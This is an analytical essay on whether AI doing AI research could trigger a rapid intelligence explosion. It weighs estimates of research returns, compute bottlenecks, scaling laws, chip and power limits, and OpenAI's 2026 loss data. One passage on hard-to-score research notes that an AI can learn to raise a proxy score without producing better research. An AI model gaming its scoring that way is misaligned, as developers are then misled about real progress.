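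The 2025 simulation by Davidson and Houlden starts later, when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Survey answers from AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28, depending on the question, and a simple economic calculation gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements.

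Their third input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They assume that training the first such AI takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations, while a human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in a lifetime of learning. Software could therefore become roughly 10,000 times more efficient just by matching people. It could also surpass them, because human learning is far from ideal. People live too short a time to learn all that a brain could hold, spend much of it on things irrelevant to their work, and often learn from poor material. Adding up such factors, Davidson and Houlden estimate that the limits are between 6 and 16 factors of ten away, a range they call a massive remaining uncertainty. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit and reaches zero there, so an explosion that starts with r above 1 eventually slows down.

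They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. They compared the new pace with recent AI progress from all sources, counting a roughly tenfold rise in effective compute as one year of progress.

| Progress, at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came about three years after ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think a thirtyfold speed-up over a whole year would need a new approach to AI.

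The 60% figure depends less on r than it may seem. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so matching three years of total progress through software alone would take six years of software progress at the recent rate. A constant sixfold speed-up would achieve that in one year, and their range for the initial speed-up implies about a 60% chance that it exceeds six. Fitting ten years of total progress into one year is harder, because the limits must also be far enough away and returns must stay high until software gets near them.

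Two variations of the simulation changed its results only moderately. Both one-year figures stayed almost the same when the developer had to retrain each new model from scratch. Letting AI speed up research gradually beforehand raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to about 32%, partly because that version uses a higher r and more distant limits. The main simulation holds compute constant, which probably makes its results too low. It also assumes that nobody pauses to study a new system, check that it is safe or assess legal risks, and any such pause would slow the loop.

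Chan and colleagues made a simpler calculation with no initial jump. They started from today's pace, with software alone doubling training efficiency about every four and a half months, and averaged recent estimates for three fields of AI research. In their calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take five weeks.

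One of the averages in this calculation looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that it at most doubles the pace. Davidson and Houlden assume that it speeds up progress by only about half, before they allow for limited compute. Using their figure in the same formula, with r unchanged, stretches the 17 months to about three years. But Chan and colleagues leave out the jump in research labour when AI takes over the work, and including it would shorten the time again.

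### How weak the evidence is

Chan and colleagues averaged three estimates of r, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9 but wide 90% intervals: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval lies wholly above 1. The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

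Research effort is hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field. That count is too low if ideas from neighbouring fields contributed to progress, and too high if many of the people counted worked on something else. Either error matters when the outside contribution grows at a different rate from the field itself. The equation has also been tested mostly on technologies and economies that grew by a few percent a year, and growth in an intelligence explosion would be far faster.

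Software progress is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Earlier estimates of r assumed about threefold. It suggests that correcting this would raise r several times over. But r compares growth rates, so going from threefold to tenfold a year multiplies it by only about 2.1, assuming the same growth in research effort. That would still raise an estimate of 0.7 to about 1.5, changing the prediction from a loop that slows to one that accelerates.

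A second finding in the newsletter, that some innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones, lowers r. One set of experiments compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from two innovations. If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries came from using a few of them in ever larger runs, and that source of progress would end if hardware stayed fixed. However, the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extrapolating to runs 100,000 times larger.

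Better data also complicates the estimate. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate much of it with other models. They also train small models on the output of large ones. In one case cited by Epoch AI, a small model kept 97% of a larger one's performance with only 3% of its training compute. Such copying makes software progress look fast, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the original. Other improvements in data might need no extra compute, and AI researchers could perhaps make them quickly. The newsletter's author now thinks an explosion is less likely than he used to, mainly because limited compute would hold it back. He still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year at about 15%.

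Estimates of r also depend on what A measures. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks steady on the usual Elo scale but exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The dividing line at r = 1 applies only if A is proportional to useful research labour. This is simple to measure when better software means more copies of the same AI. When the AI itself becomes more capable, measuring A requires deciding how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, the usual conversion undervalues gains in ability, and r is higher than the estimates suggest.

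The evidence is consistent with values of r on both sides of 1, but gives somewhat more support to values above 1. This makes an accelerating loop a serious possibility, but there is too little evidence to say whether it would take months or years. Experiments could narrow the range. Researchers could test old and new algorithms at much larger scales to find out how much of the gain depends on scale. They could give comparable research teams different amounts of compute and see how much less the teams with less compute discover. They could also measure progress in the training that follows the main run, for which Epoch AI found too little public data to establish a trend. AI companies already have some of the most useful figures, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring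 companies to report these figures.

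## How scarce computing power and hard-to-judge research slow the loop

If an AI company gained a million AI researchers overnight, it would still have the same number of chips. Most advances in AI come from trying an idea and seeing whether it works, and every trial ties up chips for hours, days or weeks. The new researchers would plan their experiments more carefully, but once the experiments were about as good as anyone could make them, more researchers would add little. Each new idea would also take more experiments to find than the last. On this view, a shortage of chips would stall the loop however clever the AI became.

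Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, calls limited computing power the best objection to an intelligence explosion and tries to answer it. The dispute is about how far thinking can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that researchers might choose experiments more carefully, or run small ones to work out how best to run the large ones. If thinking can't replace computing power, the loop fizzles out even while AI keeps adding to the research workforce.

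### Two formulas for research

Economists have standard formulas for how output depends on labour and machines, and both sides of this argument apply them to AI research. Let Y be the pace of software progress, L the research labour and K the compute available for experiments, each set to 1 at today's level. The simpler formula is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = K<sup>α</sup> · L<sup>1−α</sup>

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. With equal weights, a hundred times as much labour on the same chips makes progress ten times as fast, and ten thousand times as much makes it a hundred times as fast. Each further gain takes more labour than the last, but there is no upper limit.

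The second formula adds a number, ρ, for how easily one input can replace the other. Its name is the constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES:

Y = [α·K<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)·L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

At ρ = 1, an hour of thinking can always replace a fixed amount of computing. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. Below 0, the inputs are complements, like cooks and stoves. A kitchen with one stove can serve only so many meals, however many cooks it hires. Research has a similar ceiling because L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so even unlimited labour yields only α<sup>1/ρ</sup>·K. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, or 32 times today's pace.

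| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The figures are multiples of today's pace, assuming fixed compute and equal weights on compute and labour. The rows are fairly close together in the first column, so a company that had only just begun to add AI labour would learn little about how much its progress could eventually speed up. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with 900 times today's labour, which would make progress 30 times as fast under Cobb–Douglas, 10 times at ρ = −0.2 and just under 5 times at −0.4. Their own median guess was 8 times.

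The ceiling also depends heavily on α, the weight on compute, which Forethought treats as less important and sets at 0.5 throughout. At ρ = −0.4, reducing α from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 5.7 to about 20, while increasing it to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to 2.4. Nobody has measured α for AI research either.

### From factories to AI companies

The case for a low ceiling relies on evidence from other industries. The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing was 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research, but argued that a value like this would make the loop stall before software became ten times as efficient. Other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between about 2 and 100.

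If research effort hits a ceiling, progress slows down rather than continuing at a steady speed, because each doubling of software still needs more research than the last. With r = 1.2, a value at which the loop would otherwise accelerate, each doubling would take about 1.8 times as long as the one before.

Davidson doubts that the factory figures are a good guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey cited by Forethought, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, already slightly above the ceiling that Epoch AI's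 figure implies for unlimited labour.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because firms need time to find ways of working that suit a new mix of labour and machines. A factory might take decades to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

A fixed value of ρ also gives odd results for the past. Suppose that since 2012 the compute for AI experiments has grown 100-million-fold and research labour a thousandfold. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs have equal weight today, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by less than 1%. That is hard to believe, because a few people's work on neural networks changed the whole field that year.

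Davidson's most important technical reply is that chips matter to research only because experiments run on them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles output, whatever the value of ρ. So if better software multiplies experiments as fast as it multiplies researchers, the ceiling disappears, and whether the loop accelerates depends only on r.

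A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. If each takes 1% of a company's compute, the company can run only a hundred at once, however efficient its algorithms are. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments has fallen because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. He adds that developers can draw conclusions from smaller tests, end failing experiments early, or improve AI in ways that need few large experiments, such as better scaffolding. The objection holds only if all of these approaches run short of compute.

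He also finds the ceilings implausible. He doesn't believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would fail to speed up progress even tenfold, and he has some doubts about any ceiling below thirtyfold. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This is his weakest reply, because it rests on his own judgement and that of the AI researchers he asked, and sceptics expect less from unlimited thinking. Davidson agrees that they could defend a low ceiling.

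He thinks a ρ in that range would hardly affect the early stages of an explosion. He may be underestimating the effect, because with a thousand times today's labour, progress is three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at −0.2. His overall estimate is still cautious, at a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. That range includes the 15% estimate from Epoch AI's newsletter.

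### What better-chosen experiments are worth

AI systems have already begun to get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill with eight unpublished research tasks like those at leading AI companies. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent runs the experiments and is the same for every model, which separates judgement from programming skill. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of clock time. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the experimental compute has twice the expert's "experimental taste".

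The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 on this scale, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. The scale compares models with the best human attempt at each task, drawn from 24 experts, and Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per run. If the same gain applied to all of a company's experiments, it would have the same effect as having 2.3 times as many chips and would multiply every ceiling in the table by 2.3, so a ceiling of 5.7 would become 13.

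How fast research taste is improving depends on the measure. Measured by compute saved, it has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by final scores, it has doubled every 14.6 months, with no recent speedup. Over a year, the first rate would multiply taste by 16 and the second by about 1.8. Sherburn gave every model a fixed problem with a score attached, so the results don't show whether AI can pick problems worth solving.

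### Algorithms that work only at large scale

Small experiments help only if they predict what will happen in large training runs. Some algorithms, such as the transformer compared with the older LSTM, give small gains in small models and large gains in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a network works on each input. In this example, the design saves about 10% of the compute in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations but makes a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations four times as efficient.

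A researcher who tested this design only in small runs might well discard it. The large run would show its value, but that run uses as much compute as 100,000 of the small ones. AI researchers could instead try a design at several small sizes and extend the trend, which takes much less compute but is less reliable. Some algorithms make small models worse and improve only large ones, so a trend fitted to small runs could wrongly predict that they would make large models worse too.

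How much this inflates estimates of r depends on when someone measures the gain. If a company adopts the design when its runs use 10<sup>20</sup> operations and measures the improvement immediately, it records a 1.1-fold gain. If someone compares the old and new designs years later at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, they find a fourfold gain, mostly because of the additional chips.

Davidson accepts that this counts against an intelligence explosion, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which is too often for growing hardware to inflate the figures much. That may answer the concern about companies' internal records, but not about published estimates that compare algorithms many years apart. It also leaves open whether small experiments would be informative enough once hardware stopped growing. Davidson wants AI companies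 to publish the data that would settle how much the effect matters.

### Research that is hard to score

The supply of chips limits how many ideas a company can test, and even a finished test may not show whether an idea was good. Developers train AI by scoring many attempts at a task and reinforcing the better ones, so skills improve fastest where scoring is quick and exact. Developers can quickly measure whether a program runs faster, but the value of a new research direction may take a year to become clear. In the meantime, an AI can learn to raise whatever score is used in place of that value without producing better research.

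In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin (2026) changed the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much this could matter. In his version, research has three steps. AI first runs small experiments, whose quality depends on its judgement. The company then repeats the best result at full scale, where only some of the gain carries over. Bodkin calls this share "transfer". Finally, the higher score must lead to something of real value, such as a better model, and "validity" is how well it does so. An AI can practise transfer because each large run shows whether the small one was a good guide, but validity is much harder to practise because the true result is slow to appear and easy to fake.

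Like the AI Futures Project, Bodkin assumes that judgement about transfer improves by three standard deviations (a measure of how much researchers differ) for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. He assumes that judgement about validity improves by half a standard deviation. Moving from the median researcher to one better than about 98% of colleagues requires a gain of two standard deviations. At the 2025 pace, that would take eight months for transfer and four years for validity, or less time if progress speeds up.

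The model reaches TED-AI in February 2029 if validity improves slowly. If validity improves as fast as transfer, the date is June 2027, one month before the AI Futures Project's median. Bodkin assumed the slower rate rather than measuring it, so the 20-month difference shows how much this weakness would matter if AI had it. Once takeoff begins, it still lasts less than two years because the gains compound. Slower progress on validity would therefore give governments more extra time to prepare before takeoff than to respond during it.

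Some research takes time to judge, however good the judge is. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect, while productivity is visible at once, so people end up optimising productivity instead. He thinks AI makes this worse, because researchers who all use similar models come to have similar ideas. Tom Reed, whom Bodkin quotes, argues that outside programming, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If either is right, part of each round of improvement has to wait for real-world results. That would set a minimum for what Ord calls generation time, and faster thinking wouldn't lower it.

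Benjamin Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that people mistake AI being worse at hard-to-check tasks for AI not improving at them. He finds rapid progress even in conceptual reasoning about philosophy, where checking an answer is very hard. He argues that ease of checking is a matter of degree, and that the usual training methods still work on harder cases but take longer. Skills learned on checkable tasks also carry over to others. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks. He concedes that research taste, the skill the loop depends on most, may be one of the slower skills to improve.

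### Naam's doubts and Patel's answers

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects AI to keep improving faster than almost any other technology, but not to explode. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, each improvement in AI leads to only a tenth to a fifth as much further improvement, so the chain dies out after adding between 11% and 25% to whatever people and new chips contribute. Most estimates of r imply a much stronger loop, since their central values are above 1. Naam says he could be wrong, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and the field needs better data.

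His best point is that AI companies may need better AI merely to maintain their rate of progress, because they have kept it up so far by using exponentially more resources, and ideas keep getting harder to find. AI could then do a large share of the research without speeding up progress, so the share of work done by AI is a poor measure of how strong the loop is. In a sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would make AI dramatically more capable. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert likewise thinks self-improvement is real but loses too much to friction to cause a fast takeoff.

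Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. In November the evaluation organisation METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. This makes Naam's view that the loop is weak harder to defend, though a single doubling does not amount to a runaway loop. The finding also concerns well-scoped tasks, which are the easiest kind of work to score.

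The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites that finding in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* as one reason he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. He changed his mind because AI went from barely managing school mathematics competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 2026. Critics point out that AI still shows little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel answers that it solved the problem without that ability, and that AI companies need the ability even less than mathematicians do, because they mainly want to know which training recipe works better, while mathematicians want to understand. He thinks a persistent researcher who can connect ideas from neighbouring fields could find many such recipes. The AI researcher Sholto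 Douglas has told him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did.

Cindy Wu objected that choosing a good measure that an AI can't game takes most of the effort. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gave examples of measures he thinks are good enough: how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

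Wu also thought that he had passed over the difficulty of producing good training data. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, had compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mostly through better filtering and methods of generating text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in any other subject, so AI systems that do research might be able to as well.

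Patel's strongest argument is that an AI with narrow skills can still start the loop. He grants that current models can't do most jobs, including editing his videos. But learning algorithms are general. The transformer, for example, was designed for translation but also turned out to be good at producing text and images. An AI that was good only at finding better algorithms could therefore produce successors that are good at many things. This answers much of the worry about fuzzy skills, as long as the measures used to judge algorithms keep tracking what people want. Prediction of unseen text has been a useful measure so far, but a model can improve at it without getting much better at the jobs where current AI falls short.

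The comparison with mathematics is weaker when it comes to compute. Checking a proof takes little compute, so an AI can try a great many approaches, but to check a training recipe, a company has to train a model. Patel's persistent researcher therefore needs plenty of chips, unless it can tell in advance which recipes deserve a test, and that takes the judgement that is hardest to train. An AI company can get by with fewer chips if its AI has better judgement, and vice versa, but a company with fixed hardware and an AI with mediocre judgement would be slowed by both.

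## How hard scaling becomes and how many years that adds

In practice, AI companies' hardware isn't fixed, because they install more chips every year. How much better their models get as a result depends on the scaling law:

L = E + k·C<sup>−α</sup>

Here L is a model's error in predicting text and C is its training compute. E is the error that no amount of compute removes, since many words could follow "She opened the". The rest, k·C<sup>−α</sup>, is the reducible error. k is a constant, and a larger exponent α makes the reducible error shrink faster as compute grows.

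*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that error falls smoothly as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, over many factors of ten. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind's Chinchilla model was a quarter the size of its predecessor Gopher and beat it with the same training compute, because it was trained on more than four times as much text. In the paper's formula, one part of the reducible error falls with model size (exponent 0.34) and another with the amount of data (exponent 0.28). Splitting compute optimally between the two gives a combined exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154.

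### What each step costs

To halve the reducible error, a developer has to multiply compute by 2<sup>1/α</sup>, or about 90 when α = 0.154. This takes three years if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, close to the rate for the largest training runs of recent years. It takes over 13 years if compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, roughly what better chips would bring if budgets stopped growing.

The next halving takes another factor of 90, so cutting the error to a quarter takes about 8,100 times the original compute. Steps of equal size also get more expensive as the error shrinks:

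| Fall in reducible error | Growth in compute | Time at 4.5-fold a year | Time at 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.9 | 2 times | 5 months | 2 years |
| 0.6 to 0.5 | 3.3 times | 9 months | 3.5 years |
| 0.3 to 0.2 | 14 times | 21 months | 8 years |
| 0.2 to 0.1 | 90 times | 3 years | 13 years |

Better algorithms shorten these times, because progress depends on effective compute. If each year hardware grows 1.4-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year, and a halving again takes about three years. A slowdown in chips therefore adds many years only if software slows too, which could happen. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 analysis that extended scaling laws to include better methods, found that growth in compute had contributed more than better algorithms. Some algorithms, such as the transformer, also show most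 of their value only in very large runs, so the effects of compute and algorithms may be hard to separate.

### What a lower error is worth

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers calculate the error. At each point in a text, they look up the probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next. They then average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. This average has several names, including pretraining loss and log-perplexity.

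OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that its models haven't trained on. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability the models gave to the correct next fragment of code rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The scaling law can forecast a number like 47% fairly well, but not that new mathematics would start there. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

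Loss also doesn't reflect one stage of training. After a model learns to predict text in pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on this second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

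Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining loss also hardly changed over a longer period, the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that from April 2024 the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast as before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that these models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Anyone judging AI by pretraining loss in those years would have concluded that progress had stalled.

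Part of that gain could be temporary, because developers used little compute for reinforcement learning at first and could multiply it without adding much to their total. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the compute budget. After that, the compute for it can grow only as fast as the budget does. METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed by November 2026, which suggests that the slowdown hadn't arrived by then, at least at that company.

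### Money, power and chips

If chips get 1.4 times better each year, increasing computing power 4.5-fold a year requires spending to rise about 3.2-fold a year. Companies now spend about a trillion dollars a year building AI data centres, according to *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post about what happens when the building slows. Three more years of such growth would bring annual spending to over $30 trillion, more than a quarter of world output. The largest training runs could grow for a while by taking a bigger share of existing chips, but companies can't keep up the pace for long unless AI first makes the world much richer.

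Electricity also limits scaling. OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, was due to draw about a gigawatt in 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If its successors needed 3.2 times as much power each year, the one three years later would draw about 33 gigawatts, close to California's average consumption. That figure already assumes that chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, and the post predicts smaller gains because transistors no longer shrink much.

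The author considers chip output the tightest limit. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only one company, ASML, makes them, and it delivers a few dozen a year. Newer chips need more passes through these machines, so the computing power that factories produce each year may not grow much faster than the number of machines.

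A commenter objected that the chipmaker TSMC was short of factory space in 2026 and 2027 and would take care not to repeat the mistake, and that Google's chips and China's efforts would also add to the supply. The author answered that new factory space doesn't help without more EUV machines. The need for these machines makes a slowdown likely at some point, but its date is uncertain because ASML, which makes them, and its suppliers also have several years to expand.

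On the post's timetable, compute grows fast until 2027, grows a bit more slowly from 2028, and slows more sharply around 2032. By then, yearly production rises only slowly and companies retire old chips almost as fast as they install new ones, so the total stock nearly stops growing.

### AI that thinks fast and learns slowly

"RSI" in the post's title stands for recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI. The author expects a plain version of it between 2028 and 2032, in which AI finds the gaps in a model's abilities, writes training tasks to fill them and trains the next model. Such an AI would produce text 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person. But it could acquire a deep new skill only through another round of training, which takes weeks to months. Most of that time is already spent waiting for the chips, so automating people's work wouldn't remove the delay.

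The wait is hard to shorten. Smaller models train faster, but the author thinks today's largest models fall just short of what the loop requires, so smaller ones wouldn't be able to run it. Hardware that produces text more quickly doesn't reduce the number of operations in a training run. The remaining option is to use more chips, but in this scenario growth in the chip supply slows just as AI becomes able to run the loop by itself.

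The pace of progress then depends on robots. The post allows two or three years for AI to make robots generally useful, then three to five for industry to convert to making them. Between 2034 and 2039, robot-run factories could match human industry's capacity to build compute. If that capacity then doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in ten years. By 2044 to 2050, each round of training would take a thousandth of the time, and inventions that would otherwise have taken centuries would take months.

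The post uses "takeoff" to mean this last, explosive stage. The whole transition would take 15 to 18 years from the moment AI can do most AI research, which makes it a slow takeoff. People would have time to pass laws, see how they worked and amend them.

The author presents this as an upper bound. A breakthrough that let AI learn as it works could come at any time, and existing compute would be enough to exploit it. The author gives a 50% chance that takeoff in the post's sense happens by 2032, before the slowdown, and calls the long scenario only "not too unlikely".

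Its weakest step is the claim that slow-learning AIs would have no significant advantage over people in finding such a breakthrough. These AIs would need training rounds to master unfamiliar fields, but AI research is the field their developers train them for first. Millions of copies could also work on it at once. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI progress to become much faster once AI automates research, even if the feedback loop never accelerates.

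One commenter thought that a drought in new ideas lasting until 2040 or 2050 would be the longest since before the vacuum tube. The author replied that, in a sense, inventing the transformer took more than 60 years. The commenter answered that transformers would have been useless before computers became fast enough, just as nobody could have written Minecraft in the 1960s. That helps explain the delay, but it also supports the author's broader point that good ideas often have to wait for hardware. One participant attributed more than 90% of algorithmic progress to growth in compute. If that is right, algorithmic progress would slow along with growth in the chip supply.

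Other readers disputed the dates for robots because they expected investors to fund mass production before AI made robots profitable, as they had with data centres. The author answered that some AI data centres also existed before ChatGPT, but the trillion-dollar boom came only several years after a profitable product existed. Even if the readers are right, earlier investment would shorten the scenario by a few years without changing its form.

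The need for real-world experience, as well as compute, could slow AI's learning. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real work inside organisations. Companies have to wait for those cases to occur, and customers may not want to be test subjects. He would count it against his view if skills learned in games carried over to open-ended tasks, or if developers built truly convincing simulations. Cotra worries that AI companies will train a general and flexible system almost entirely on simulated tasks and their own internal work. Narayanan's limit would then delay AI's effects on shops and hospitals, but AI could become far more capable before most people saw it at work.

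### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published its loss record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) explained that the figures would help competitors, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the record's 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

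Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take roughly three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. He also thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027.

The scaling law predicts that steady growth in compute will bring a smaller fall each year, so the acceleration means that either effective compute began to grow much faster or something changed that the formula leaves out. How much faster it would have to grow depends on E, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. Assuming α is 0.154, going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about 4 times the effective compute if E is 0.4, and about 42 times if E is 0.6. At 4.5-fold growth a year, the first would take 11 months and the second two and a half years.

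gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation for the jump. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply those two years of ordinary human research together and use the spare compute it had built up. The next big model came five or six months later, enough time for one very large run. On this account the steep line is mostly catching up, and it will flatten once the backlog is gone.

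Anthropic's record gives this some support. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR thinks the change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test data, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

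The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Depending on how METR fits the trend, the new pace is 4 to 10 times the old one. OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text, and Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The capability indices of METR and Epoch AI also don't show a matching break in early 2026. Three METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use long stretches of output, which would allow benchmark scores to rise while loss stays flat, or loss to fall while scores stay flat.

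Raschka wants to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help a great deal by separating the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods. Without that chart, the record is good evidence that scaling didn't become prohibitively hard in 2026, as many people had expected. It is much weaker evidence against the slow-learning scenario, which is about a chip shortage that hasn't begun yet. If loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, after the backlog of old research has run out, the scenario will look much less plausible.

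### Postponing takeoff or lengthening it

Difficulties that AI developers meet before AI can do most AI research delay takeoff, while later ones make it last longer. Only the later ones give people more time to respond once the signs are clear. Davidson similarly distinguishes evidence that AI will automate research sooner from evidence that progress will accelerate afterwards.

Suppose developers have to halve the reducible error once to reach AI that can do most AI research, and once more to reach AI far beyond the best humans. Each halving takes 90 times as much compute. Compute grows 4.5-fold a year, except where growth slows to 1.4-fold, and algorithms don't improve.

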